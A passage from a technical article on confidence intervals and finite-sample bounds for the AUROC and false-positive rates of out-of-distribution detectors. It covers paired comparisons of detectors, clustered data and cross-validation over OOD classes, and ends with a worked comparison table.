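A × ln(A/L) + (1 − A) × ln((1 − A)/(1 − L)) = ln(2/δ) / k
```

Solving the same equation for a value above A gives the upper limit. In the same case, the limits are 0.872 and 0.924. For a one-sided limit, ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ). With the 15 perfectly separated anomalies, the lower limit on AUROC is then 0.82 at δ = 5%, which is much more informative than an interval of 1 to 1.

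Xu and Tan apply both methods to heart patients, using age as the score. There are 4,453 patients with a heart attack on record and 8,318 with a normal electrocardiogram. Ages are grouped, so the order of patients within a group is unknown. Even without sampling error, the AUROC can therefore only be narrowed to a range, which is 0.720 to 0.764 under one of their assumptions. The pairing method widens this range to 0.702–0.781. The two bands widen it further, to 0.687–0.797, because they hold under all of the assumptions at once.

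These guarantees are conservative. In simulations with a nominal coverage of 95%, the pairing method covered the target at least 99.58% of the time, and the two bands covered it in every repetition. The pairing method also wastes data when the groups differ greatly in size, because the surplus in the larger group does not increase k. Xu and Tan found some such cases where the bands were narrower.

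A DKW band has constant width, which makes it very loose at very low FPRs. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) reviews other finite-sample bands, by Berk and Jones and by Dümbgen and Wellner, that narrow near 0 and 1, roughly as the standard error does. These bands could replace the Monte Carlo bound in a conformal FPR, and their guarantee wouldn't depend on simulation error.

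### Comparing two detectors

Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.90 and detector B has 0.89 on the same 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% DeLong intervals are 0.886 to 0.912 for A and 0.875 to 0.903 for B. The intervals overlap, but the overlap does not settle whether A is better.

Comparing two detectors requires the error of the difference between their AUROCs, in which the error they share cancels. DeLong's method accounts for this by subtracting before it computes variances. For each image, it takes detector A's share from step 1 or 2 and subtracts detector B's. It then divides the variances of these differences by m and n and adds the results to get the variance of the AUROC difference.

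The result depends on the correlation between the two AUROCs:

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.97 points | −0.9 to 2.9 points |
| 0.4 | 0.76 points | −0.5 to 2.5 points |
| 0.8 | 0.44 points | 0.1 to 1.9 points |

A's advantage is significant at the usual 5% level if the correlation is 0.8, but not if it is 0.4. The separate intervals are the same in every row, so readers can't use them to tell which row applies. Two conformal AUROCs help even less, because each is only a lower limit. For readers to know whether the difference is significant, a benchmark would have to publish the score of every image or the result of the paired test.

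The reduction in data needed can be large. For two medical tests with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.80, Shu and Zou calculate how many patients a study needs for an 80% chance that the lower limit on the difference is at least 0.05. The study needs 127 patients if the correlation is 0.8 and 434 if there is no correlation.

With SVHN as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, Bomatter and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.986 for their detector (interval 0.984 to 0.987) and 0.984 for an older one (interval 0.982 to 0.985). They print their own result in bold as the best. Their detector may well be better, but we can't tell from these overlapping intervals.

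Paired tests can still be inconclusive. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) applies paired DeLong tests to networks that detect pneumonia in children, using a test set of about 600 images. Most differences between the pretrained networks were too small for the tests to detect.

Xu and Tan's pairing argument can also give a finite-sample guarantee for the difference between two AUROCs. With the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality, however, detecting a gap of one point would require about 74,000 in-distribution images and as many out-of-distribution images.

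For false positive rates at fixed thresholds, the counterpart of DeLong's test is McNemar's test. *QRNet* (2026) uses both to compare detectors of malicious QR codes. McNemar's test ignores the images on which the two detectors agree. Suppose A flags 100 of 1,000 ID images and B flags 120. If both flag the same 90 images, A alone flags 10 and B alone flags 30. Detectors with equal false positive rates would produce a split at least this uneven only 0.2% of the time. If both flag only 40 of the same images, the split is 60 to 80, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

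FPR@TPR95 needs a paired bootstrap because the thresholds also vary with the sample. Each resample contains the same images for both models, which preserves the correlation between their results. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap for other metrics that lack a simple formula.

### Images that are not independent

Every method so far treats the images within each sample as independent. That assumption fails if a test set has several scans of each patient or many frames of each video. It also fails for the small ADBench tables, which have repeated rows.

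The damage depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. With B observations per group, the variance is larger than for independent data by a factor called the design effect:

```
design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)
```

With ρ = 0.1 and 30 scans per patient, the design effect is 3.9, so 1,000 scans contain about as much information as 256 independent ones. Anglin simulated nearly this case, with 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts. Agresti–Coull intervals that ignored the grouping covered the true value only about 65% of the time.

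Dividing the sample size by the design effect and allowing for the small number of people restored coverage to about 95%. Resampling can also account for the grouping of texts by person. A cluster bootstrap resamples people and keeps all their texts, while a hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts of each person drawn. With 20 people, 30 texts each and Anglin's added pseudo-observations, the cluster bootstrap's intervals covered the true value 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical bootstrap's 94.7%. With only three texts per person, the cluster intervals had about the right coverage and the hierarchical intervals were too conservative.

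*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests detectors that monitor a trained controller, called a policy, and raise an alarm when something such as a sensor or motor fails. One policy can produce thousands of time steps, but they all reflect the same behaviour and the same fitted detectors. Mittag and colleagues therefore trained ten policies in each of six simulated environments and bootstrapped whole policies, with 10,000 resamples.

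Their results also show why pairing is useful. Their detector has an average AUROC of 0.958 (interval 0.953 to 0.963), and a variant that does not use the policy's actions has 0.949 (interval 0.944 to 0.953). These intervals touch, but the paired difference is 0.010, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.011, which excludes zero.

Ten policies is a small sample for a bootstrap. If the policies' results are normally distributed, the intervals for single environments should be about a fifth wider than the bootstrap makes them. The intervals for averages over all six environments are less affected because they use 60 policies.

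Resampling can't remove a bias that all policies share. Detector scores tend to drift during an episode even when nothing goes wrong, so if late faulty steps are compared with early normal ones, the drift can be counted as detection. Mittag and colleagues compare each faulty step with the same time step of a matching fault-free run. In a pilot with one policy and no matching, the gain from using actions appeared to be 0.09 instead of 0.010.

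### Cross-validation over OOD classes

The intervals above treat the split into training and test data as fixed. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, vary it with a form of cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set once. They divide the ID data so that every part contains all classes in the same proportions as the full dataset. They put each OOD class in only one part, so that detectors that train on OOD examples are not tested on OOD classes they have already seen. When classes form a hierarchy, such as breeds within species, each part contains OOD classes from every higher-level group.

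They tested the scheme on eight detectors and 11 pairs of ID and OOD data. Ten pairs use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID data, and the OOD data include textures, digits and letters. The eleventh splits CIFAR-100 into ID and OOD classes. As a reference, they repeated random splitting and training 100 times and recorded which detectors differed significantly. They then ran the cross-validation 10 times and counted how often it found the same differences.

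For pairs of detectors that differed in the reference, cross-validation also showed a difference in an average of 8.0 to 9.86 of the 10 runs, depending on the metric and significance level. The average was highest for the TPR at an FPR of 5%, and was 8.9 or 9.2 for AUROC. For pairs that did not differ in the reference, cross-validation showed a difference in an average of 0.5 to 2.1 runs.

Some of these false detections may not be errors. For the TPR metric at the 5% level, 15 of the 18 false detections across nine pairs of detectors came from two pairs that had narrowly missed significance in the reference, with p-values of 0.059 and 0.074.

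The agreement shows that the scheme can replace 100 random splits with less computation. The agreement is weaker evidence about new data, because the reference uses the same datasets. The scheme includes variation from retraining and from the choice of OOD classes, which DeLong's method and the conformal bound leave out. But it provides no guaranteed limit, and the training sets overlap, so the results from different parts are not independent.

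### One case, all the intervals

The table applies the methods to a detector with a measured AUROC of 0.90 on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images. The ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread. The one-sided limits allow a total failure probability of 5%. The conformal values use the asymptotic formula to approximate the Monte Carlo bound, and the fourth row adds the sharper Hoeffding margin for the OOD images.

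| Method | Samples covered | Holds at finite n | One-sided lower limit | Two-sided 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeLong with logit | both | approximately | 0.888 | 0.886 to 0.912 |
| Stratified bootstrap | both | approximately | about 0.889 | about 0.887 to 0.913 |
| Conformal AUROC | ID only | yes, apart from simulation error | 0.876 | none |
| Conformal AUROC with Hoeffding margin | both | yes, apart from simulation error | 0.843 | none |
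| Random pairing | both | yes | 0.875 | 0.872 to 0.924 |
| Two DKW bands | both | yes | 0.816 | 0.809 to 0.954 |

The random-pairing limit is almost as high as the conformal AUROC, even though it also accounts for sampling error in the OOD images, so it is the better choice here for a guaranteed limit on AUROC alone. The conformal bound is more useful for limiting the false alarm rate at a threshold the user picks after seeing the curve, because the pairing method can't do this. The conformal bound also doesn't require the OOD images to be a random sample. The two bands are wide because they limit both axes of the ROC curve at every threshold.

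The conformal AUROC is not always more cautious than DeLong's one-sided limit, because it rises with the number of ID images. With 9,000 ID images and still 1,000 OOD images, it is 0.892, about the same as DeLong's limit. With unlimited ID images it would be 0.90, and a conformal AUROC computed this way would exceed the true AUROC for about half of all OOD samples.

For an ordinary results table with large test sets, DeLong's interval on the logit scale is accurate and easy to compute for AUROC, as is the bootstrap interval for FPR@TPR95. The pairing limit is safer when there are few anomalies or the detector is nearly perfect. A claim that one detector beats another requires a paired interval for the difference, whichever method is used for the individual scores.
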